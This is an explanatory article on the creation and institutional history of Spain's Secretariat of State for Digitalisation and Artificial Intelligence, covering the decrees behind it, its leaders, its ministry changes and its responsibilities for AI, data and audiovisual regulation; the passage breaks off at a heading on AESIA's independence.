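# Spain's Secretariat of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence: creation and institutional history

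## How was the Secretariat of State created in January 2020?

The Secretariat of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence (SEDIA, from its Spanish initials) proposes and carries out the Spanish central government's policy on the digital economy and artificial intelligence. Prime minister Pedro Sánchez created it on 12 January 2020 by royal decree, a government regulation that the King signs. It began inside the new Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation under Nadia Calviño, also the government's third vice-president, and moved to a separate digital ministry in late 2023. Carme Artigas, a specialist in big data and AI, was the first Secretary of State to run it.

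Spain set up the secretariat through three royal decrees in a little over six weeks. The decree of 12 January created and named it, the decree of 28 January placed an existing government IT body under it, and the decree of 25 February set out its functions.

### Ranks in a Spanish ministry

Spanish administrative law divides a ministry's senior offices into two groups. The minister and the secretaries of state are "superior bodies", which give political direction. The "directive bodies" below them manage the work. An under-secretary runs the ministry's shared services, such as personnel. A secretary-general often has the same rank as an under-secretary but runs a field of policy. Directors-general head the main administrative divisions, called directorates-general, and sub-directors-general head the units inside them. A director-general must normally be a career civil servant, and the government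 must write any exception into a decree and justify it.

| Rank | Office in the digital part of the ministry, early 2020 | Decree |
|---|---|---|
| Minister | Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation | 2/2020 |
| Secretary of State | SEDIA, and a sister secretariat for telecommunications | 2/2020 |
| Secretary-general, with the rank of under-secretary | Digital Administration, under SEDIA | 139/2020 |
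| Director-general | None under SEDIA until March 2021 | – |
| Sub-director-general | Infrastructure and Operations, among others | 403/2020 |

Parliament did not vote on any of these offices because it had already empowered the prime minister to create, change and abolish ministries and secretariats of state by royal decree, under Article 2.2.j of Law 50/1997, which regulates the Spanish government. Sánchez cited that article in the preamble to *Real Decreto 2/2020, de 12 de enero* (2020), published in the *Boletín Oficial del Estado* (BOE), Spain's official gazette. He did not need a proposal from another minister. By contrast, Law 40/2015, the general law on public administration, requires the Council of Ministers, Spain's cabinet, to deliberate on the decree that creates offices ranked from under-secretary down to sub-director-general.

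Members of parliament can still question the minister about the result. The Ministerio de Asuntos Económicos y Transformación Digital's *Comparecencia de la Vicepresidenta Tercera y Ministra de Asuntos Económicos* (2020) is the text of the speech in which Calviño presented the new department's policy to the economy committee of the Congress of Deputies on 13 February 2020, when the secretariat had existed for a month. Any later prime minister can move or abolish a secretariat of state just as easily, using the same instrument.

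### The three decrees

Royal Decree 2/2020 divided the central government into 22 ministries and took effect on 13 January 2020, the day the gazette published it. Article 16 makes the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation responsible for economic policy, reforms to improve competitiveness, telecommunications and the "information society", an older label for policy on internet use and online services. It also assigns the ministry policy for digital transformation and for the development and promotion of artificial intelligence. The article names three secretariats of state, for Economy and Business Support; Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence (SEDIA); and Telecommunications and Digital Infrastructure (SETID), but does not list their functions.

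The first appointments followed within two days, though the sources differ slightly on the date. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation's press page, *The Government strengthens the area of digital transformation with two new Secretariats* (2020), is dated Monday 13 January and already names Artigas for SEDIA and Roberto Sánchez for SETID. On 16 January, the trade publication eSmartCity (2020) reported that the Council of Ministers had appointed both "last Tuesday", which was 14 January. The later date is the better one for the formal act, since the preamble to the decree on under-secretariats in the BOE (2020) records that the cabinet deliberated that day. The press page most likely announced the names the day before. On 21 January, Calviño filled the first post under the new Secretary of State by naming Lucía Velasco Jones director of Artigas's private office, with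 effect from the same day (BOE, *Orden ETD/49/2020, de 21 de enero*, 2020).

Royal Decree 139/2020 of 28 January set the structure of every ministry down to the level of directorate-general. The only directive body it placed under SEDIA was the General Secretariat for Digital Administration, which runs shared information technology for central government. The preamble to the BOE's *Real Decreto 139/2020, de 28 de enero* (2020) describes the changes mostly as a redistribution in which existing bodies followed the secretariats of state to which they now belonged, though some bodies were new and others changed their names. The government ruled out extra money, so the new directive bodies had to draw their staff and funds from existing resources. Ministries kept charging expenses to the old budget headings until the finance ministry could adapt them.

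Royal Decree 403/2020 of 25 February completed the structure of Calviño's ministry down to the sub-directorates and assigned functions to each body. *Consejo de Ministros* (La Moncloa, 2020), the prime minister's office record of that day's cabinet meeting, lists the decree under Territorial Policy and Civil Service. That ministry formally proposes decrees on the organisation of government, so its name also heads the published text, although Calviño initiated the decree. The decree took effect when it was published on 27 February, and the gazette printed a correction on 13 March.

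Until that day the new secretariat worked largely with the old ministry's structure. Royal Decree 2/2020 kept existing units and posts in place until the detailed decrees were ready. It also preserved delegated powers, so officials could keep signing contracts and deciding pending files. The 2018 decree organising the old ministry stayed in force until 27 February 2020, according to the consolidated text in the BOE (2018).

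### What SEDIA replaced

Calviño had also led the old department, the Ministry of Economy and Enterprise, which dated from June 2018. It had two secretariats of state, one for Economy and Business Support and one for Digital Advancement. The January 2020 reform kept the economic secretariat under the same name. Royal Decree 2/2020 abolished the Digital Advancement secretariat, which had covered telecommunications and the information society, and divided digital affairs between SEDIA and SETID.

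Roughly, SETID took over networks, and SEDIA took over the uses that people, companies and public bodies make of them. eSmartCity reported at the time that SETID would promote connectivity and the roll-out of the digital infrastructure needed for Spain's technological transformation, and would also handle regulation and coordination with European and international programmes. SEDIA received digital services, the digital economy and AI. Spanish laws and contracts contained many references to the abolished Digital Advancement secretariat. The government used a final provision of Royal Decree 2/2020 to redirect each reference to whichever new body took over the relevant power, rather than amend them one by one. The old name can therefore mean SEDIA in one law and SETID in another.

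The largest body SEDIA inherited, the General Secretariat for Digital Administration, came from the Ministry of Territorial Policy and Civil Service rather than the old economics ministry. Its transfer was one of the main points of the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation's January announcement. Before 2020, one ministry had promoted digital technology in the economy while another ran the government's own systems. The transfer put both tasks under one Secretary of State.

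There was a good deal of continuity in telecommunications, and the first head of SETID had until then been director-general of telecommunications. SEDIA was more of a new organisation. It combined part of the old secretariat's work with a body from another ministry, and its title included artificial intelligence, unlike those of the two 2018 secretariats.

### Why an economics ministry?

Royal Decree 2/2020 gives the official reasons for the reform in a single sentence of its preamble, which covers all 22 ministries and does not mention digital policy. The sentence describes the reform as necessary to advance Spain's priority objectives, carry out the government's political programme and make the administration more effective and efficient.

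The ministry's press announcement was more specific, and presented the two secretariats as a stronger commitment to digitalising the Spanish economy. The ministry gave a fuller explanation in September 2020, when it set up an advisory council on digital transformation. The preamble to the BOE's *Orden ETD/920/2020, de 28 de septiembre* (2020) called digital transformation one of the fundamental levers for restarting growth, reducing inequality and raising productivity. It added that the government had made this a priority and had built it into its structure by creating the ministry. If AI policy is mainly a means to growth and productivity, an economics ministry is a natural place for it.

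As minister of Economic Affairs, Calviño also chaired the Delegated Committee for Economic Affairs, the cabinet committee that coordinates economic policy between departments. The cabinet re-established the committee on 25 February, at the same meeting that approved SEDIA's functions. According to La Moncloa's record, its members included the ministers of finance, industry, labour, education and science. Most digital programmes need the cooperation of several of these departments, and the committee gave Calviño a standing forum in which to ask for it.

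The choice also left responsibility for AI research unclear. Article 19 of Royal Decree 2/2020 gives the Ministry of Science and Innovation responsibility for science, technological development and innovation "in all sectors", which on any ordinary reading includes research on AI. The decree does not separate this responsibility from Calviño's mandate to develop and promote AI. SEDIA was also responsible for both promotion and regulation from early on, and a department whose main business is growth may not be the best judge of rules that may slow a technology down.

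### The founding functions

Article 1 of the BOE's *Real Decreto 403/2020, de 25 de febrero* (2020) describes the ministry's digital responsibilities as telecommunications policy and policy for digital transformation, "in particular" the digitalisation of public administrations. The article mentions artificial intelligence only in SEDIA's name. The emphasis on public administration fairly reflects the secretariat's initial responsibilities, because Digital Administration came with many existing duties and systems.

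Article 8 sets out SEDIA's own functions, and the government has rewritten it more than once. The first revision, in March 2021, inserted a new Directorate-General for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence between the Secretary of State and the sub-directorates. According to the preamble to the BOE's *Real Decreto 147/2021, de 9 de marzo* (2021), the directorate-general took over some of SEDIA's functions and the sub-directorates that had answered directly to the secretariat. The parts of article 8 that the preamble does not mention very probably date from February 2020.

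They include the general mandate, which is to promote the digitalisation of society and the economy in a way that respects individual and collective rights and the values of the Spanish legal order. To that end SEDIA promotes and regulates digital services and the digital economy, deals with professional bodies, industry and universities, pushes the digitalisation of the public sector, and coordinates these matters with other ministries and levels of government. The more specific tasks include:

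- planning and supervising the government's policy on digital administration;
- creating universal electronic public services, across borders where appropriate;
- cooperating with other public administrations, partly through shared platforms;
- handling international relations on digital society, together with the foreign ministry;
- exercising the ministry's powers over internet domain names ending in .es.

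The Secretary of State also chairs the ICT Strategy Commission, a committee on information technology in government, on the minister's behalf. Under the same text, two public bodies, Red.es and INCIBE, answer to the ministry through SEDIA. The Secretary of State chairs Red.es, a public business entity for digital programmes. Red.es was already part of the old ministry's structure, and the government had adjusted its statute in 2018 to fit that structure (BOE, 2018). INCIBE, the National Cybersecurity Institute, is a state-owned company.

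SEDIA's exact AI functions in its first year are harder to establish, because the 2021 decree gives the new directorate-general a single list of 26 functions without marking those SEDIA had exercised before. AI was almost certainly among the inherited functions, since the first unit under the new directorate is a Sub-Directorate for Artificial Intelligence and Enabling Digital Technologies, and the preamble refers to sub-directorates moving across from the secretariat. The functions that fit such a unit are drafting and evaluating the Spanish AI strategy, and preparing rules on AI and related technologies such as cloud computing, including their ethical side. Today's consolidated text of article 8 also contains items that certainly came later, all from 2023: SEDIA's sub-directorates for cybersecurity and for grants, and its link with AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisory agency.

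The evidence is firmer for Digital Administration. Article 9 of the BOE's *Real Decreto 403/2020, de 25 de febrero* (2020) governs this body, and none of the later amendments listed in the finance ministry's annotated copy rewrote that article. The body's functions in February 2020 were mostly operational. It ran data centres and the communications network linking central government with other Spanish administrations and the European Union. It managed the entry point through which suppliers send electronic invoices to the state. It also directed a Cybersecurity Operations Centre and was responsible for the national security and interoperability schemes, the rules by which public bodies protect their systems and make them work together.

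Article 9 also gave the Secretariat of State some control over other ministries. They had to obtain its technical report on the specifications for contracts to buy computer equipment and services, and it defined technical standards and data policies for central government.

The transfer from the Ministry of Territorial Policy and Civil Service was only partial, however. Under article 9, Digital Administration designs and runs the technology in several areas, while the other ministry's Directorate-General for Public Governance keeps a role in governing or managing the service. This applies to the government's transparency website and its general online access point. The two bodies also jointly draft rules on electronic procedure. When it was created, SEDIA therefore depended on a ministry outside Calviño's control for part of its public-sector work.

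The ministry soon added two divisions to the secretariat through the BOE's *Orden ETD/803/2020, de 31 de julio* (2020): a Data Office and a unit for planning and carrying out programmes.

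## Who has led it, and how did it change ministry in 2023?

Three ministers and three secretaries of state have been responsible for SEDIA since January 2020, all under Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez. Between 20 November 2023 and 24 September 2024, his government moved the secretariat to a new ministry, enlarged that ministry, and changed both the minister and the secretary of state twice.

| Post | Holder | Start | End | Royal decrees |
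|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | Nadia Calviño | January 2020 | 21 November 2023 | 829/2023 (digital policy leaves the economics ministry) |
| Minister | José Luis Escrivá | 21 November 2023 | 6 September 2024 | 835/2023 (appointment); 1236/2023 and 1240/2023 (departure and reappointment on 29 December 2023) |
| Minister | Óscar López | 6 September 2024 | In office in late 2026 | 890/2024 (appointment) |
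| Secretary of State | Carme Artigas | 14 January 2020 | 27 December 2023 | 1223/2023 (departure) |
| Secretary of State | Mayte Ledo | January 2024 | September 2024 | Cabinet appointment |
| Secretary of State | María González Veracruz | 24 September 2024 | In office in late 2026 | 984/2024 (appointment) |

The gazette records each departure as a *cese*, a word used for both resignations and dismissals, so the decrees give reliable dates but little evidence of why each person left.

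### The first step: a separate digital ministry

Sánchez formed a new government in November 2023, after that summer's general election. He reorganised the ministries through the BOE's *Real Decreto 829/2023, de 20 de noviembre* (2023). The decree took effect on 21 November and repealed the January 2020 decree that had created SEDIA. Article 22 established a new department, initially called the Ministry of Digital Transformation (*Ministerio de Transformación Digital*), with two secretariats of state, SEDIA and SETID. The new ministry took over the digital responsibilities of Calviño's old ministry unchanged, from telecommunications to the promotion of artificial intelligence.

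SEDIA itself changed very little that day. The decree abolished the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation but not SEDIA or SETID, which moved to the new department under their existing names. Older laws that mentioned them therefore still referred to the right bodies. The 2020 reform had been messier because it split one digital secretariat between two successors. As in 2020, existing units and posts stayed in place until the government approved a detailed structure, which it did for the new ministry in February 2024. Delegated powers, however, continued until they were expressly revoked or delegated again.

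Calviño kept economic policy and the reforms meant to improve competitiveness, and took over trade from the industry ministry. Her department became the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Enterprise, with one secretariat of state for Economy and Business Support and another for Trade. She remained first vice-president of the government.

The new digital minister, José Luis Escrivá, came from the Ministry of Inclusion, Social Security and Migration and was not a vice-president. SEDIA gained a minister who at first was responsible only for digital affairs, but lost one who ranked second in the government and had chaired the cabinet committee on economic affairs. Losing such a senior minister was a disadvantage for a secretariat whose programmes depend on other ministries, although it is hard to say how much difference it made in practice.

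### The second step: the civil service

The Ministry of Digital Transformation kept that name for less than six weeks. On 29 December 2023, Sánchez amended his November decree through the BOE's *Real Decreto 1230/2023, de 29 de diciembre* (2023), which took effect the same day. The new decree moved responsibility for public administration, the civil service and public governance, along with the Secretariat of State for the Civil Service, from the finance ministry to Escrivá's department. The department became the Ministry for Digital Transformation and the Civil Service (*Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública*), with its digital remit unchanged.

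The second step coincided with Calviño's departure for the European Investment Bank, the European Union's public lending institution. EU finance ministers had chosen her as its next president on 8 December, and her term began on 1 January 2024. The BOE (2023) for 29 December shows the reshuffle that followed:

- Calviño left both the first vice-presidency and the economy ministry.
- Carlos Cuerpo replaced her as economy minister.
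- María Jesús Montero, the minister of finance and civil service, rose from fourth to first vice-president and kept only finance.
- Escrivá left the Ministry of Digital Transformation and took over its enlarged successor, all on the same day.

Calviño's departure explains when the second step happened better than it explains what changed. She had not been responsible for digital policy since November, and the December decree did not change the article on her economy ministry. Sánchez could have replaced her without moving the civil service. The most likely connection is Montero, who gave up part of a large ministry when she became first vice-president. This is an inference from the sequence of appointments, since none of the decrees links the two.

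The transfer made some administrative sense for SEDIA because its General Secretariat for Digital Administration had, since 2020, shared several tasks with the Directorate-General for Public Governance, which was in another ministry. From 29 December, one minister was responsible for the work of both. The ministry divided that work internally as part of the changes of 2024.

### What reasons did the government give?

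Sánchez justified the first step in one sentence of the preamble, almost identical to the one he had used in January 2020. The BOE published it as the reason for reorganising all 22 ministries. Neither preamble mentions digital policy, so they don't explain why it was moved into the economics ministry or later taken out.

The preamble to the December decree gives even less explanation. It cites the legal provision that lets the prime minister reorganise ministries, then sets out the changes.

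The November move has at least two plausible explanations. A separate ministry gave AI and telecommunications their own seat in the cabinet while EU recovery money was passing through both secretariats. It also meant that digital policy would not have to change ministers again if Calviño, a candidate for the bank since August, left. The second explanation fits the dates well, but no official text supports it.

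### Artigas's resignation and the vacancy

Artigas announced her resignation on 19 December 2023 and said she was returning to the private sector, where she had worked before 2020. On 8 December, the Council of the European Union and the European Parliament had reached a political agreement on the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Spain held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2023, so its representatives negotiated on behalf of the member states, and Artigas led that work.

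The cabinet approved her departure on 27 December, at Escrivá's proposal. The BOE's *Real Decreto 1223/2023, de 27 de diciembre* (2023) thanks her for her services, a standard courtesy, and gives no reason. She had stayed for five weeks under the new minister, until four days before the Spanish presidency ended, which fits a plan to see the AI Act through and then go. Escrivá may well have wanted his own person in the post, since her successor was his closest aide. These explanations are compatible with each other and with the reason she gave. She remained involved in AI policy as co-chair of the United Nations' advisory body on AI, a role she already held.

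Artigas's work seems to have moved from strategy to regulation. The government presented its national AI strategy in December 2020. In November 2023 it approved Royal Decree 817/2023, which set up a controlled environment where companies could test their AI systems against the draft European rules.

The post was then vacant until January 2024. The gap was short but awkwardly timed, because SEDIA had no political head on the day its ministry took on the civil service. The practical harm was probably small, since the directorates carried on under their existing structure and Belgium took over the Council presidency on 1 January, along with the remaining work on the text of the AI Act.

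### Ledo's eight months

The cabinet filled the vacancy with Mayte Ledo, until then the head of Escrivá's private office. According to Newsbook, a trade publication, she had also run his office at the Ministry of Inclusion, Social Security and Migration from 2021. Ledo is an economist who had spent about two decades at the bank BBVA, where from 2011 she was responsible for regulatory trends and relations with supervisors. This was useful experience for a secretariat about to apply a large new European regulation. Artigas, by contrast, had come from the data and AI business.

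The main AI decision of Ledo's term was a new national strategy, which the cabinet approved on 14 May 2024, leaving her little time to carry it out. The strategy gave a central place to language models trained in Spanish and the country's other official languages.

Newsbook reported that Agustina Piedrabuena Moraleda succeeded Ledo as head of the minister's office. Piedrabuena had advised the old Digital Advancement secretariat, then SETID, and also Calviño's ministry, so she had worked in or alongside every version of the digital department since 2018.

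### September 2024: López and González Veracruz

Escrivá left the government in September 2024 to become governor of the Bank of Spain. Óscar López replaced him on 6 September. López had been Sánchez's chief of staff since July 2021 and had spent most of his career in the Socialist party (PSOE) as a member of parliament and organiser.

The cabinet changed both digital secretaries of state on 24 September, eighteen days after López took office. The BOE's *Real Decreto 983/2024, de 24 de septiembre* (2024) removed María González Veracruz from SETID, and its *Real Decreto 984/2024, de 24 de septiembre* (2024) appointed her to SEDIA. Antonio Hernando replaced her at SETID. He had worked in the prime minister's office as deputy to the chief of staff, a post López had previously held.

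The government announced the change without explaining it. The Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service's *María González Veracruz and Antonio Hernando, new Secretaries of State* (2024) covers the two appointments and the appointees' careers, but does not mention Ledo. The simplest interpretation is that she left because Escrivá had. She had followed him from one ministry to another, and a new minister usually chooses his own senior team.

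The change also brought in a different kind of leader. Calviño and Escrivá were economists who belonged to no party, and Artigas and Ledo came from business, whereas López and González Veracruz are party politicians. González Veracruz has a degree in biochemistry and holds a post as a secondary-school physics and chemistry teacher. She had sat in the regional parliament of Murcia and in the national Congress, and had handled science, innovation and new technologies on the PSOE's federal executive. These roles and her time at SETID gave her more direct experience of digital policy than a purely political appointee would be expected to have.

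As Secretary of State, González Veracruz has presented AI mainly as a matter of rights and work, alongside competitiveness. In June 2026 she told a summit of DigitalES, a technology industry association, that AI should extend rights, strengthen competitiveness and make the digital transformation more humane (Muñoz-Gallego, 2026, *González Veracruz impulsa la IA como clave para derechos y competitividad*). In October she told trade unionists in Murcia that the effect of AI on employment was a priority to address and regulate, according to *María González Veracruz* (2026), an account by UGT Región de Murcia, the union that hosted the event. By then she was also a parliamentary candidate, and she used part of the speech to attack the right over wages and cuts, so it is weaker evidence of the secretariat's priorities than the June speech.

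In August 2026, López announced €180 million to speed up companies' adoption of AI (Europa Press, *El Gobierno reparte 180 millones para acelerar la implantación de la IA*, 2026). In November, the ministry hosted a meeting in Madrid at which Ibero-American countries approved an alliance on AI (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, *Los países iberoamericanos aprueban en Madrid la Alianza Iberoamericana de Inteligencia Artificial*, 2026).

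### Did the turnover do damage?

SEDIA had three heads within nine months, counting from Artigas's departure, and the turnover probably disrupted its work. Ledo left about four months after the cabinet approved the 2024 strategy, and each new team needed time to learn its brief.

Over the whole period, though, the secretariat has been fairly stable. Artigas served for almost four years and González Veracruz has served for more than two, together covering over six of SEDIA's nearly seven years. Neither of the 2023 decrees changed the secretariat's name or the ministry's digital remit, and the new Secretary of State in 2024 came from another office in the same ministry.

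Industry's complaints have been more about results. El Español's *A Óscar López le "sobra ambición digital"* (2026) described an industry pleading to be heard while López defended the government's record on AI at a conference in Santander. The newspaper wrote that the government was now avoiding Sánchez's promise of a chip factory and had not made clear how it would use European funds. A change of minister does not explain the avoidance well, since Sánchez made the promise himself and has led the government throughout. Turnover may have contributed to the lack of clarity about the funds, but López had been minister for two years by then and had had time to resolve it.

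### Who holds the posts in December 2026?

López and González Veracruz very probably still hold both posts, now in an outgoing government. The conservative Partido Popular won the general election of 29 November 2026 and has a parliamentary majority with the far-right Vox, according to Europa Press' *El PP gana las elecciones y suma mayoría absoluta con Vox* (2026). A day later, *Resultados de las elecciones generales del 29N, en directo* (Pardo García, 2026) described Sánchez as acting prime minister. Under the Spanish constitution, an outgoing government stays on until the next one takes office.

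Both were in office during the campaign. Europa Press' *El Gobierno ve un mensaje de "radicalidad"* (2026) refers to López by his full ministerial title on 22 October. In September, he had said he would remain minister while a candidate in Madrid for as long as Sánchez saw fit, as Europa Press' *Óscar López dice que compatibilizará el Ministerio con la candidatura a Madrid* (2026) reported.

González Veracruz headed the PSOE's list for Congress in Murcia, which elDiario.es' *María González Veracruz e Irene Jódar Pérez, cabezas de lista del PSRM* (2026) announced on 15 October. She was still giving interviews as a candidate four days before the vote (Reche, 2026, *María González Veracruz*). She did not step down as Secretary of State to run. A local notice of 14 November, *María González Veracruz visitará Los Alcázares* (2026), gives her that title and lists her plans to inspect public works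 at 11:30 and join a party gathering at noon.

The next government will choose its own people and may not keep the ministry. In October, the El Español column *¿Réquiem por el Ministerio de Transformación Digital?* (2026) judged that the ministry would not last much longer. The same newspaper's *La élite europea en política digital* (2026) counted only six digital ministries among the 16 most influential countries in Europe. SEDIA might remain even if Spain abolished its digital ministry, since it has already outlasted one ministry.

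## What is it responsible for, and how has that changed?

As of December 2026, SEDIA is responsible for policy on AI and data, and for regulating online and audiovisual services. It drafts rules, runs support programmes and awards grants. It no longer handles cybersecurity or runs the government's own computer systems, the largest function it inherited in 2020. The government made most of these changes by decrees in February and November 2024.

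### New units in 2020 and 2021

Calviño made the first addition by ministerial order, which is enough to create a unit below the rank of sub-directorate. The order, signed on 31 July 2020 and in effect from the end of August, created a Data Office and a Planning and Programme Execution Division, both directly under the Secretary of State.

The preamble in the BOE gives two reasons for the Data Office. Many EU countries already had a chief data officer, and officials had proposed a Spanish equivalent while drafting the February 2020 decree. The pandemic then led to scattered apps and data projects across government, which needed a single coordinator. The office had to design safe ways for companies, citizens and public bodies to share data, set data standards for central government, and build a centre of expertise in data analysis. The Planning and Programme Execution Division prepared SEDIA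 for new EU funds and drew up the budgets of SEDIA, Red.es and INCIBE.

In March 2021 the cabinet added the Directorate-General for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence. According to the preamble in the BOE, the pandemic had accelerated digitalisation, Recovery Plan money was coming and the economy needed public investment quickly. The new directorate had four sub-directorates, for AI and enabling technologies, the data economy, digital society, and talent and entrepreneurship. The government allowed someone from outside the civil service to run it because it wanted a head who knew private industry as well as the technology.

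The 2021 decree gave the directorate four cybersecurity functions but did not assign them to any of its sub-directorates. In May, the ministry authorised the directorate to delegate all four to the head of the Digital Society sub-directorate (BOE, 2021).

### Cybersecurity, grants and AESIA in 2023

Cybersecurity and grants each got their own sub-directorate in 2023, almost certainly through Royal Decree 204/2023 of 28 March. The Ministerio de Hacienda's annotated copy, *Real Decreto 204/2023, de 28 de marzo* (2023), lists the articles on SEDIA and its directorate-general among those amended. The preamble to the BOE's *Real Decreto 204/2023, de 28 de marzo* (2023) gives only the general aim of completing and updating the ministry's structure so that it could work more effectively.

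The cybersecurity and grants units both answered directly to the Secretary of State. The cybersecurity unit drafted rules for the private sector, inspected digital services and promoted online safety, especially for children and vulnerable groups. The grants unit processed applications, checked how recipients had spent the money and reclaimed it where necessary.

On 22 August 2023 the cabinet approved the statute of AESIA, the AI supervisory agency, and attached it to the ministry through SEDIA. Parliament had authorised the agency in a December 2022 law on start-ups. The BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (2023) presents the agency as early preparation for the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, which would require each member state to choose a supervisory authority.

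### February 2024: data rises and digital administration leaves

The BOE's *Real Decreto 210/2024, de 27 de febrero* (2024) set out the first detailed structure of the new ministry. Three directorates-general now answered to SEDIA:

- Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence, which had existed since 2021;
- Data, which was new;
- Strategic Planning in Advanced Digital Technologies and the New Language Economy.

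The last of these studied technological trends and promoted the "New Language Economy", a programme to develop an industry around Spanish and the country's other official languages. The office probably dated from Royal Decree 1009/2023 of 5 December, which listed the senior offices of every ministry, since the February preamble mentions adding only the data directorate to that list.

The Directorate-General for Data took over most of the work given to the Data Office in 2020, and it ranks higher than that office did. It also represents Spain on the European Data Innovation Board and promotes the use of public datasets to evaluate government policies. The cybersecurity sub-directorate moved down the hierarchy, from directly under the Secretary of State to within the Directorate-General for Digitalisation and AI.

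In February 2024, Royal Decree 210/2024 placed the General Secretariat for Digital Administration under the Secretariat of State for the Civil Service. The ministry's previous structural decree still had it under SEDIA, according to the final text in the BOE. It may have left SEDIA a few weeks before February, under the decree of 5 December.

The transfer of Digital Administration was the largest loss in SEDIA's history. SEDIA's general mandate no longer included promoting the digitalisation of the public sector, and its article no longer made the Secretary of State chair of the ICT Strategy Commission. The preamble gives no specific reason for the transfer, but the move put Digital Administration in the same secretariat as its partner in several services, the Directorate-General for Public Governance. SEDIA kept a smaller role in government technology through its data directorate, which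 designs data policy for central government and applies it together with Digital Administration.

The General Secretariat then became a separate agency, the State Agency for Digital Administration. Royal Decree 1118/2024 of 5 November 2024 approved the agency's statute, and the General Secretariat continued its work until the agency was ready. The agency was operating by June 2026, when the government reorganised its departments.

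### The November 2024 reorganisation

The cabinet approved Royal Decree 1185/2024 on 28 November 2024, two months after María González Veracruz moved from SETID to SEDIA. The decree took effect the next day. SEDIA gained audiovisual services from SETID, and SETID gained cybersecurity and oversight of INCIBE.

The preamble to the BOE's *Real Decreto 1185/2024, de 28 de noviembre* (2024) justifies the first transfer on the grounds that AI and other key technologies had transformed the audiovisual sector. This is a rather weak reason, because the same is true of many industries that SEDIA does not regulate. A better one is that SEDIA already drafted the rules for online platforms, and audiovisual regulation now covers video-sharing platforms as well as broadcasters. González Veracruz's move may also have contributed, since she had been responsible for audiovisual services at SETID.

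The case for moving cybersecurity to SETID is more concrete. Telecommunications operators already had legal duties to manage security risks, with additional rules for 5G networks, and SETID was responsible for that field. The government argued that the security of networks and of other digital services had become so closely linked that one team should handle both. SETID's general secretariat added "Digital Security" to its name and gained a sub-directorate for it. INCIBE also moved because it works with the ministry on cybersecurity for companies and the public.

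The decree also abolished two of SEDIA's three directorates-general, the one for digitalisation and AI and the one for strategic planning. It created two others, so the total remained three:

- The Directorate-General for the Regulation of Digitalisation and Audiovisual Communication Services covers online services, digital rights and skills, entrepreneurship, and audiovisual media.
- The Directorate-General for Artificial Intelligence covers AI and related technologies, and took over the language programme.
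- The Directorate-General for Data kept its existing structure.

The government's general reason for the new structure was to arrange SEDIA's powers by field. It is easier to follow than the old one, in which a single directorate handled AI, cybersecurity, online platforms and digital skills. AI now has a director-general with no responsibility for the other three fields.

The government also centralised some responsibilities in a new Office for Digital Spain 2030 and Internationalisation, directly under the Secretary of State, which leads the drafting of digital strategies and manages international relations. The directorates lost part of that role. In February 2024 the digitalisation and AI directorate was responsible for drawing up, coordinating and evaluating the national AI strategy, whereas the new AI directorate implements and monitors it. The government removed the word "design" from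 two of the data directorate's functions.

### What does the AI directorate do?

The directorate has two units. Its stated mission is to promote the use of AI and other enabling technologies in an ethical way that respects citizens' rights. The other technologies include language and image processing, the internet of things and distributed ledgers.

The Sub-Directorate for the Promotion and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence does most of the policy work. It implements the AI strategy, drafts rules, deals with ethical questions and monitors how Spain applies AI legislation. It also manages research programmes and encourages businesses to adopt AI.

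The AI Governance and Planning Division coordinates public bodies' plans for AI with EU programmes, supports strategic planning and organises public debate about the technology's risks and possibilities. It also promotes the New Language Economy and monitors that programme's projects under the Recovery Plan. It took over much of this work from the abolished strategic planning directorate.

Responsibility for AI inside government is still split. The division coordinates and carries out public bodies' AI plans, while the State Agency for Digital Administration has its own department for disruptive technologies. The government has instructed that department to coordinate with SEDIA's AI and data directorates.

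### Rules, grants and supervision

SEDIA's work on AI consists mainly of writing rules, promoting the technology and awarding grants. AESIA checks whether AI systems comply with the law.

The AI testing environment that Royal Decree 817/2023 set up, known as a regulatory sandbox, is an example of the rule-making role.

The directorate responsible for a grant programme provides technical reports, and an evaluation committee decides on the applications. The Grants Sub-Directorate handles the procedure and drafts the award proposals, which the director-general for the field signs. After the award, the sub-directorate checks the accounts and can start proceedings to recover the money. It still answers directly to the Secretary of State and serves all three directorates.

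AESIA can inspect AI systems and impose penalties where European law gives it that power. AESIA's *Información Institucional* describes its task as working with other public bodies to remove or reduce the risks AI can create in areas such as safety, privacy, health and equal treatment. Its statute preserves the existing powers of the health and labour authorities, so AESIA is not the only supervisor of AI in medical products or at work.

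SEDIA and AESIA have clearly divided responsibilities for AI, but that division doesn't cover all of SEDIA's work. SEDIA's digital and audiovisual directorate inspects and penalises online services itself. It also manages the official list of qualified trust service providers, which supply services such as electronic signatures, and processes audiovisual licences and disciplinary cases against media companies.

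In addition to its supervisory role, AESIA's statute requires it to stimulate the AI market, support innovative projects, run a voluntary certification scheme and help carry out AI programmes.

### How does SEDIA direct Red.es and AESIA?

Red.es and AESIA each have their own legal personality and answer to the ministry through SEDIA. The Secretary of State sets policy for both and chairs them, Red.es under the ministry's structural decree and AESIA under the agency's statute. SEDIA also exercised the ministry's oversight of INCIBE, a company, but the decrees did not make the Secretary of State its chair.

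As president of AESIA, the Secretary of State represents the agency, calls and chairs meetings of its Governing Council, and has the deciding vote in a tie. She also proposes the agency's director and the members of its internal Control Committee, and can issue the resolutions and guidelines the agency needs for its work. eSmartCity (2023) reported that the Governing Council also includes the director and four representatives of the ministry.

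The appointment of the first director shows how this works. The statute required the council to hold its first meeting within three months and to appoint a director at that meeting. The ministry announced the council's members in December 2023, while Carme Artigas was president. The gazette published the appointment of the director, Ignacio Belda Reig, only in June 2024. The council had approved him on the proposal of its president, by then Mayte Ledo, who also signed the notice (BOE, 2024).

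In June 2026 the government tightened ministries' control over public bodies in general. The BOE's *Real Decreto 466/2026, de 10 de junio* (2026) requires these bodies to submit their strategic plans to the ministry responsible for them, which must approve the plans within six months, by mid-December 2026. State agencies without a multi-year management contract, which sets their objectives, must obtain one by the same deadline.

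### Is AESIA independent enough?

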